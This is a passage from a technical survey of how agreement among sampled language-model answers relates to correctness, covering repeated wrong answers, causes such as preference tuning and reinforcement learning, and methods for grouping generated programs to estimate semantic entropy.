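Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known model versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini each answered 48% of the questions correctly, but gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 81% of the questions, compared with 63% for gpt-4.1-mini. This supports the finding that gpt-4.1 answers more consistently without being more accurate. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement is a worse guide to correctness for gpt-4.1 than for gpt-4.1-mini.

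A small test of Claude models took ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Among high-agreement answers, 20% were wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

#### Harder questions and newer models

Unanimous answers are much more likely to be wrong on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that on three standard medical question sets, all eight candidate answers agreed for 55% to 59% of questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level set, all eight agreed for 29% of questions, and 79% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

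In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions, each with the options in eight different orders. GPT-6.1-sol chose the same answer in all eight orders on 81% of the questions, and 21.5% of those answers were wrong. These repeated errors make up about 61% of the errors the model made with the options in their original order. A preference for one position in the list can't easily explain them, because the options changed position.

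The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had similar error rates among their unanimous answers, between 17.8% and 20.9%. They differed much more in how often they were unanimous. GLM-5.3-Flash gave the same answer in every order on only 35% of questions. Song and colleagues ran all six models with little reasoning effort, so the models might do better with more.

The experiment also included twelve specialized models that compute a probability for each option and pick the most probable one, with no random sampling. When the order stayed fixed, these models gave the same answer to eight identical requests on 92% to 100% of questions, and gave the same wrong answer every time on 49% to 72%. Their agreement comes from the way they select answers, so it is not evidence that an answer is right.

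In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They requested each judgement twelve times, using four prompt formats. GPT-6 Astra gave the same label all twelve times for 28 of 30 statements, and 6 of those labels were wrong. Those 6 statements account for 72 of its 85 wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label every time for 25 of the 30 statements, and one of those labels was wrong. On another 93 contracts, with one statement each, it repeated the same label every time for 76 statements and was wrong on 6 of those. These samples are small, and the reference labels come from an existing dataset that the researchers did not recheck.

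Across these experiments, the error rate among agreeing answers mostly rises with the overall error rate:

| Model and task | Wrong overall | Wrong when answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, law school admission test | 2.7% | at most 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, contracts (93 statements) | 15.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, contracts (30 statements) | 23.6% | 21.4% |
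| GPT-6.1-sol, graduate-level and legal questions | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| gpt-4.1, GPQA | 52% | 48% |

The number of answers and the definition of agreement vary from row to row, so small differences between rows mean little. But someone who measures a 1% error rate among unanimous answers on easy questions can't expect the same rate on hard ones.

Comparable counts do not appear to exist for programs written by models from late 2026. Both Wei and colleagues and Valentin and colleagues tested older models.

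### How well agreement ranks answers

Tan and colleagues tested whether four kinds of error detector can tell wrong answers from right ones. The first averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". The third computes semantic entropy from ten samples. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations.

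The researchers built one test set with self-consistent errors and another with the same number of inconsistent errors, then added right answers to each. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, followed by the range across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors, Llama on SciQ | Inconsistent errors, Llama on SciQ | Self-consistent errors, range | Inconsistent errors, range |
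|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy does poorly here largely because of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose mistakes on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy of those mistakes is close to zero. A right answer can at best tie with them, and if its samples vary, it looks less trustworthy than they do. If all the errors have an entropy of exactly zero, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy. An AUROC of 0.46 would then mean that 92% of the right answers have zero entropy.

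The other detectors don't compare samples, but they too did worse on self-consistent errors for every model and question set. So these errors resemble right answers in ways other than consistency. Probes, which a later section covers, did best.

In practice, both kinds of error occur together. If both test sets contain the same right answers, a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. With the figures for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.80 if 20% of errors were self-consistent and 0.63 if 60% were. The same method can therefore rank answers well for one model and poorly for another.

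#### Evidence that agreement is informative

Despite these failures, agreement usually carries some information about correctness. For twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right. All twelve correlations were positive, and they remained clearly above zero when Ding allowed for repeated use of the same questions. They were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), and gpt-4.1 had the lowest value on each benchmark.

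These correlations look weaker than they are, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If p is the share of right answers and no two questions have the same agreement, then

correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

By this formula, the lowest correlation, 0.20, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest, 0.59, to about 0.87. These AUROCs are approximate because ties are common when samples agree. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar range of AUROCs for agreement, from 0.61 to 0.85.

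When small models answer hard questions, more agreement between samples may not mean higher accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) groups answers to difficult science questions by agreement. In the group with the highest agreement, a Qwen model's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. A Llama model's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than in its lowest-agreement group.

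Agreement seems to be a better guide to correctness for programs. For seven models, Wei and colleagues correlated semantic entropy on each problem with the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed. Programs with more varied behaviour tended to pass fewer tests, with correlations from −0.60 for gpt-oss-20B to −0.74 for GLM4-9B. The correlation didn't consistently strengthen or weaken with model size. Entropy over wordings predicted test results much less well, with correlations from −0.43 to 0.27.

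Part of this strong correlation is inevitable, however, because when programs disagree on an input with only one right output, at least one of them must be wrong. A strong correlation over all problems therefore doesn't show how often programs that agree completely are right.

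## Why a model's wrong answers converge

When independent samples all give the same wrong answer, the cause must lie in the model or the prompt. Researchers have proposed several causes: misleading patterns in the training data, later training that narrows the range of answers, long reasoning, and wording that produces the same misreading in every sample. Experiments support some of these much better than others.

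### A steady preference for one wrong answer

The simplest explanation is that the model assigns high probability to one wrong answer on every draw. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tests whether this is enough to explain how strongly wrong answers agree.

The researchers used questions that a model had answered in several separate runs, each with 32 or 50 samples. They set aside one run whose most common answer was wrong and used the other runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer to that question. They then simulated runs of independent samples with those probabilities, kept the ones whose most common answer was wrong, and compared their agreement with that of the real runs. If agreement averages 60% in the simulated runs and 80% in the real ones, a steady preference accounts for three-quarters of the agreement in the real runs.

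For three GPT-4.1 models, this fraction was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, it was 1.00 to 1.06 on both benchmarks, so a steady preference accounts for all of their agreement. The small excess over 1 comes from estimating each preference from only three other runs, and the researchers reproduced it in simulation.

The apparent difference between models may come from how people collected the answers, and the researchers say they can't separate the two explanations. Each open model received one fixed prompt, whereas the GPT-4.1 answers come from Ding's coursework data, in which participants wrote their own prompts. Suppose the model answers 12 in 90% of samples under the prompt used for half of a question's runs, and 15 in 90% of samples under the prompt used for the other half. Agreement is 90% in every run, but when the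 runs are pooled, the model appears to give each answer about 45% of the time. Simulated runs of 50 samples would then show only about 50% agreement, and the fraction explained would be 0.56.

Two details support this explanation. On both benchmarks, the fraction was lowest for gpt-4.1-mini without step-by-step prompting. That setup had almost seven runs per question, compared with about 2.5 for the others, so its estimates probably mixed more prompts. Also, when the simulation let the preference vary from run to run, it produced more agreement on AIME than the real runs did. So with a fixed prompt, there is little sign of anything beyond a steady preference. The analysis does not show where that preference comes from.

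### When an answer's frequency should match its accuracy

In theory, pretraining, the first stage of training, should make repeated errors rare. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text and becomes a base model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls a model semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right as often as its share of the samples suggests. For example, among questions where the most common answer makes up 70% of samples, that answer should be right 70% of the time. If every sample from a perfectly calibrated model gave the same answer, that answer would be right.

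Their explanation starts from the loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives its preferred one a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

−(0.6 × log 0.7 + 0.4 × log 0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 on all these questions would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

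The rest of the argument is partly conjecture, because only weaker versions of its two assumptions have been proved. The first is that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The second is that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

The theory therefore applies to models trained only to predict text, on questions that resemble the training data, when the model can predict its own answers. It doesn't cover models that have gone through reinforcement learning. It also doesn't cover models that work through a problem before answering, because they usually can't predict their final answer in advance.

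Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The models ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, and the questions covered trivia, other factual knowledge and mathematics. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, regardless of size. Models with further training were often overconfident, meaning that their most common answer was right less often than its frequency among the samples suggested.

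Reasoning before answering made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, even when many samples disagreed with it. A strict agreement threshold would reject many of these right answers, which wastes effort but doesn't let errors through.

### Misleading patterns in the training data

A model that predicts text well will also reproduce people's common mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory does not cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because these questions don't resemble the training data in the way the theory requires. They expect models to behave differently on it but did not test this.

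Even fully accurate training data can lead to confident errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* with 20,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each fact with an adjustable probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers picked the fact at random. They then trained small models on half of the people and used other invented people to test whether standard methods could detect wrong answers.

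Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when ρ was 0.9. A model that learns a pattern that holds for 90% of people answers just as confidently for the other 10%. The researchers also trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models said it less often as ρ increased, and increasing their size from 100 million to a billion parameters didn't solve the problem.

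This is good evidence that a misleading pattern can cause confident errors, because the researchers varied only the pattern. However, they tested detection methods that use token probabilities, attention and internal activations, not agreement between samples.

Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, by collecting ten answers to each of a set of short factual questions. They also checked how often the names in the question and in the most common answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. They reported that the ten answers agreed more when the names appeared together more often, even when the answers were wrong. This is only a correlation, because the researchers could not vary the models' training data.

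### How later training narrows the range of answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many then use preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

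Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often ten answers to a TruthfulQA question all fell into a single cluster:

| Model | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B, after DPO as well | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
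| Qwen3-14B, after all later training | 28.5% |

Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO. The Mistral comparison supports this because it separates the training stages, but the effect there is small. The Qwen difference is large, but it combines the effects of every later training stage. The Llama result shows that DPO doesn't always have much effect.

These figures also depend on how the answers are grouped. Liu clustered them mainly by shared pairs of words, so a model that repeats one phrasing may appear to have settled on one meaning. In a larger test, which counted right and wrong answers together, this method put all ten answers into one cluster for 40% of questions, while a comparison based on numerical representations of meaning did so for 79%.

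#### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models usually also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This should make samples agree more often on the right answer, but it can also narrow the range of wrong answers.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) counted the distinct answers that a Llama and a Qwen model gave to mathematics problems during training, and compared them with the distinct answers in the same number of samples from each model before training. Training reduced the number of distinct answers even on problems where every answer so far had been wrong.

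This is surprising because those problems should have had no direct effect on the model. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so when every attempt fails, none is better than average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Song, Kempe and Munos therefore conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. The comparison is inexact because the model may have failed on different problems before and during training, but it is still the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of wrong answers.

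In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the narrowing affects only wording. They compared two models, both already trained on a stronger model's solutions, before and after reinforcement learning. They sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points partway through solutions to mathematics problems, then had a language model group the continuations by meaning. After reinforcement learning, the largest group's share of continuations was 3 percentage points higher for Qwen3-8B and 7 points higher for Gemma-3-12B. The average number of groups fell by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and 8 for Gemma-3-12B.

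A maze experiment showed that reinforcement learning can also suppress valid alternatives. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of mazes before this training and 13.0% after it. When the researchers blocked moves into walls, the earlier version solved 62.6% and the later one 39.2%. The later version made fewer illegal moves but also explored fewer legal routes.

Narrower reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more repeated errors. Saha and colleagues took all 200 starting points from solutions with correct final answers, and they measured how the reasoning continued, not which final answers it reached. Reinforcement learning also helped the models recover after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall in entropy can mean a model has dropped errors, redundant wording or useful alternative solutions.

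### Reasoning with the same weights

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training data and methods, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried to avoid this problem by switching a hosted model's reasoning on and off, but the provider ignored the setting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models because they can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

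Althoubi tested models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, at temperature 0.6.

With reasoning turned off, the models still wrote out some working, averaging more than a thousand tokens per problem. Turning reasoning on made their outputs about 4.5 times longer. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning, rather than with none.

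#### The collision index

Althoubi measures how concentrated the errors are with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The sum is over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose two of eight samples are right, four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Six samples are wrong, so C = (4 × 3 + 0 + 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six gave 12, C would be 1, and if all six were different, it would be 0. C is calculated only from the wrong answers, so it isn't simply a measure of accuracy.

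The table shows the average index over questions with at least two wrong answers:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights and use the same questions for both.

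A more serious problem is that the two modes fail on different questions. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 may be unusual problems on which wrong answers tend to coincide whether or not reasoning is on. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions with at least two wrong answers in both modes. The 32B model had too few such questions on AMC to compare, but the index rose in all nine remaining comparisons, with a median increase of 0.12.

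The individual increases are uncertain because often few questions could be matched. In the matched analysis, the 95% interval excludes zero in only three of nine cases according to the printed results, or four according to the accompanying text. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence than any single increase.

Althoubi also points out that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is right more often will produce fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as varied.

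The experiment shows that reasoning concentrates errors in these two models, but it doesn't explain why. Longer reasoning may correct random slips and leave misunderstandings, which are more likely to recur. More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied.

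#### Why majority voting loses little overall

Concentrated errors should make majority voting less useful, because the wrong votes are less likely to be split among several answers. But reasoning also leaves fewer problems where the split matters, because if most samples are right, the vote will be right however the errors are distributed.

Althoubi counted the problems with fewer than half of their samples right, which usually meant at most three out of eight. Reasoning reduced their average share across the ten comparisons from 36.9% to 13.6%. These shares overstate how many problems voting can decide, because they include problems where every sample was wrong and no vote could produce the right answer.

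On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The first gain is three times as large, but the model also made three times as many errors with reasoning off. Voting removed about the same share of errors in both cases (32% and 31%).

Concentrated errors may still make the vote less accurate on the hard problems that remain. When only a minority of the 8B model's samples were right, the vote was right 13.0% of the time with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. For the 32B model, the figures were 20.1% and 14.9%. There were too few of these problems to rule out chance.

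Agreement also became a slightly worse guide to correctness. For the 8B model, reasoning lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks combined. The 32B model showed similar decreases. Results varied by benchmark, and agreement was more informative with reasoning off in only three of the five.

### Reading the question the same wrong way

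Samples can also agree on a wrong answer because they are all based on the same interpretation of an unclear question. Suppose a programming task is to find the second-largest number in a list, but the instructions don't specify whether repeated numbers count separately. For the list 5, 5, 3, the answer is 5 if they do and 3 if they don't. If the hidden tests require 3 and every sampled program returns 5, all the programs fail even though they agree.

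Misread task descriptions may explain some repeated programming errors, such as those in Wei and colleagues' example, where the programs all count the wrong steps. This remains a conjecture, because no experiment appears to have measured how many repeated programming errors have this cause.

There is better evidence that a prompt's wording can produce confident errors on factual questions, even when the question itself is clear. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first found trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model consistently answered correctly across one greedy answer and five samples. They then asked the same questions after a different introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

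The models sometimes gave wrong answers under the new prompts, even though they had just shown they could answer correctly. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The threshold allowed some variation, so the samples for these answers didn't necessarily all agree.

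The problem was worse in models with further training. Under the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions caused confident errors under both prompts. When they measured certainty with semantic entropy, 7% to 27% of the questions that caused a confident error under at least one prompt did so under both, compared with 3% to 11% expected by chance. Some questions are therefore prone to confident errors under different wordings, but most of these errors appeared under only one of the two prompts. Rewording the prompt could reveal many errors that drawing more samples with the same prompt would miss.

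## When programs that differ are counted as the same

A pipeline can also underestimate uncertainty when the samples differ, because the grouping step may put different programs in one cluster. Suppose five of ten programs are right and the other five share a mistake. The entropy should be 0.69 nats, but if the grouping step does not separate the two groups, all ten programs form one cluster and the entropy is 0. The pipeline then accepts the cluster and may return any program from it, so it has an even chance of returning a wrong one.

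The grouping step can also make the opposite mistake and put programs that behave identically into separate clusters. This raises the entropy and can make the pipeline reject correct programs, whereas merging programs that differ lowers the entropy and can make the pipeline accept incorrect ones.

Grouping methods inevitably make some mistakes because no general procedure can test whether two programs are equivalent. The methods instead compare something simpler, such as the programs' text or their outputs on a few inputs.

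### Comparing programs as text

The methods that need the least compute compare programs without running them. Some use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Others use CodeBLEU, a score that combines overlap in wording, syntax and data flow between variables.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, point out that changing `<` to `<=` may barely move a program's embedding but can change its output on every test. Two programs with different variable names and loops may have very different embeddings and still return identical results. Grouping programs by embedding can therefore merge programs that behave differently or separate ones that behave the same.

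The original form of semantic entropy groups answers with an entailment model. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 1,711 programming problems: 1,055 in Python from LiveCodeBench, 386 in Java, and 270 in SQL. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5) answered each problem once by greedy decoding and ten more times at temperature 1. The paper then measured how well the uncertainty scores predicted whether the greedy answer was right.

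For more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the entailment model put all eleven answers in one cluster. The entropy was then zero whether the code was right or wrong, and the AUROC was mostly close to 0.5, no better than chance.

Clustering discarded some of the information in the entailment model's probabilities by turning them into yes-or-no decisions. A score based on the probability that two programs don't contradict each other had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

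### Asking a language model to compare programs

Bouchard and colleagues replaced the entailment model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They call the entropy of the resulting clusters functional entropy. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Language | Clusters from the entailment model | Clusters from the language model |
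|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

Functional entropy or one of two related scores from the same judgements ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. One exception was GPT-4o on SQL, where the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the best of the three scores.

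#### How often the judge is wrong

To find programs that had been wrongly grouped together, the researchers ran the programs in each cluster that had more than one member. For Python, all members gave the same outputs on the benchmark's tests in 96% of these clusters, for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini. For SQL, they did so in 97% of clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports these results as 93–97% precision.

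The SQL figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers could only check whether each query was right or wrong, not compare the outputs. A cluster of queries that are wrong in different ways still counts as correctly grouped. GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the SQL problems, so many of its clusters could have passed this check even if the judge had grouped them poorly. The Python check was stricter but left out cases where a program crashed. Including them lowered the figures to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94% for GPT-4o-mini.

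Wrong splits were more common. In Python, the judge separated 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 18% of GPT-4o-mini's from the main group of answers with the same outputs. In SQL, it separated 45% and 42% of their correct queries from the other correct ones. Equivalence is harder to recognize in SQL because the same query can be written in many ways. The true rates may be lower, because programs that agree on the tests can differ on other inputs. Bouchard and colleagues consider wrong splits less serious than wrong merges because wrong splits make the pipeline too cautious.

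Using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, while using GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07.

Results from different research groups vary much more. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.86, but He and colleagues measured only 0.61 for semantic entropy when a language model grouped the programs. They sampled at temperature 0.6 instead of 1, and that model may have grouped programs less accurately. Some of their comparison figures may be wrong, because they report identical AUROCs and correlations for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini with one of the competing methods.

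A language model can compare programs when running them is impractical, for example because they need a private database. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the programs instead when that can be done reliably.

### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs and records the conditions that lead to each path through the code. For example, the line "if n > 100" creates one path for n > 100 and another for n ≤ 100. A solver then looks for a counterexample, an input on which two programs give different results. This can reveal a difference that affects only n = 101, which random testing would probably miss.

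Sharma and David group programs this way using CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python. They allow ten seconds for each pair of programs and put the two in the same cluster if CrossHair finds no counterexample, whether it has proved them equivalent or run out of time.

Programs with many branches or loops are most at risk of being wrongly counted as the same, because the number of paths can double with every branch. Twenty branches in a row can create about a million paths, and loops can add many more. Sharma and David draw five programs per problem, which makes ten pairs. If the search runs out of time on all ten, all five programs are counted as the same and the entropy is zero, no matter how much they differ.

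The published algorithm can put two programs in the same cluster even when the search finds a difference between them, because it treats two programs as equivalent if both are equivalent to a third. For example, if CrossHair finds an input on which programs A and C differ but runs out of time when it compares each of them with program B, all three end up in one cluster.

Wei and colleagues used the same tool with a 30-second limit and reported that it often ran out of time on complex programs. They also found that, unless someone specifies which inputs are valid, the tool may try impossible ones, such as a negative array length, and wrongly separate programs that differ only on those.

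Sharma and David report that the correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed did not weaken significantly on medium and hard problems. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, it was −0.56 or −0.51 for an older GPT-3.5 model, depending on how they weighted the samples. However, the programs were short, averaging 13 lines for easy problems and 22 for hard ones. Their method also gives every invalid program its own cluster, which raises the entropy without any search.

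Counting two programs as different when the search doesn't finish would prevent these wrong merges. But the model would then look uncertain about long programs even when all of them were correct.

### Running programs on shared inputs

The most direct method runs every program on the same inputs and merges those with identical outputs. It makes a wrong merge when none of the inputs reveals the difference. If two programs differ on a share δ of possible inputs, the probability that m independent random inputs all miss the difference is

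(1 − δ)ᵐ

as Ravuri and Amarasinghe show. The table gives this probability for several values.

| Share of inputs on which the programs differ | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If two programs give different outputs on 1% of inputs, testing them on ten randomly chosen inputs will miss the difference about nine times out of ten, while testing them on 1,000 will miss it about once in 23,000 attempts.

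Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that hundreds of inputs are enough because most real bugs affect a sizeable share of inputs. That share depends on how the inputs are chosen. Suppose two programs look for the largest number in a list, but one starts with 0 as the largest number so far and so fails when every number is negative. If each test is a list of ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, a test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of revealing the bug. A thousand such tests would miss it 38% of the time, although a single list chosen to be all negative would reveal it.

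A language model can deliberately include unusual cases when it writes the inputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe had GPT-4o write inputs without expected outputs. The formula does not apply to inputs chosen this way, and a model may overlook the same unusual cases in both the inputs and the programs it writes. Valentin and colleagues were concerned that a model's code might look better when tested on inputs from the same model, so they started from the benchmark's own inputs.

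A method can also miss differences between programs because of how it uses its inputs. To estimate incoherence, Valentin and colleagues compare only one randomly chosen pair of programs on each input. Suppose one of ten programs differs from the rest on 1% of inputs. The chosen pair includes that program and one of the others with probability 0.18, so the chance of detecting the difference on any one input is 0.0018. With a thousand inputs, the method would miss the difference about 17% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every program ran on every input.

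Still, Valentin and colleagues detected only slightly more faulty tasks when they used 100 times as many inputs, so having too few inputs probably explains only a small part of the errors that incoherence misses. In the remaining tasks, either the programs make the same mistake, or the random changes to the inputs rarely produce an input on which their outputs differ.

#### Several valid outputs and slow programs

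Running programs causes wrong splits when a task has several valid outputs, such as any ordering of a list.

Comparing outputs also doesn't show whether a program is fast enough. Ravuri and Amarasinghe grouped 100 programs, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku, for each of 219 LiveCodeBench tasks. The largest cluster failed the benchmark's tests on about half the tasks. Seven of these tasks allowed several valid outputs, and in 52 the approach was valid but too slow. A slow program and a fast one can return the same outputs on small inputs, so they can share a cluster even though only the fast one passes.

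### Five grouping methods compared

Wei and colleagues tested entailment, embeddings, CodeBLEU, symbolic execution and shared inputs on the same problems. For each method, they calculated the correlation between semantic entropy and the share of hidden tests that the programs passed. Shared inputs consistently gave the strongest correlation across four models. CodeBLEU gave a weaker correlation because it can miss a small change that alters what a program does. The other three methods generally gave much weaker correlations still.

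They also compared entailment with shared inputs as a basis for accepting programs, setting the threshold so that the pipeline accepted 10% of the wrong programs. With entailment clusters, it accepted only 9% to 12% of the correct programs, depending on the model, about as many as if it had accepted programs at random. With clusters from shared inputs, it accepted 36% to 81%.

### Measuring how much programs differ

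Semantic entropy treats all differences between clusters alike. Two programs that disagree on one input in ten count as just as different as two that disagree on every input. He and colleagues instead measure the distance between clusters i and j:

dᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ δₖ

Here N is the number of inputs and δₖ is the difference between the two clusters' results on input k. The difference is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they differ or only one program crashes. If both crash, it is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type.

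They combine these distances in two ways. Semantic distance entropy (SDE) adds up the distances over all pairs of clusters, weighted by pᵢ and pⱼ, the shares of samples in the two clusters:

SDE = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ, over all pairs with i < j

The second score, DSDE, compares the other clusters only with the cluster c that contains the first program, which is the one the user would see:

DSDE = Σ pᵢd꜀ᵢ, over all clusters i other than c

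For example, suppose ten programs fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The second cluster differs from the first on one input in ten, and the third differs from both on every input. Then SDE = 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.104. If the first program belongs to the largest cluster, DSDE = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. If it is the only program in the third cluster, DSDE is 0.9. The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats in both cases.

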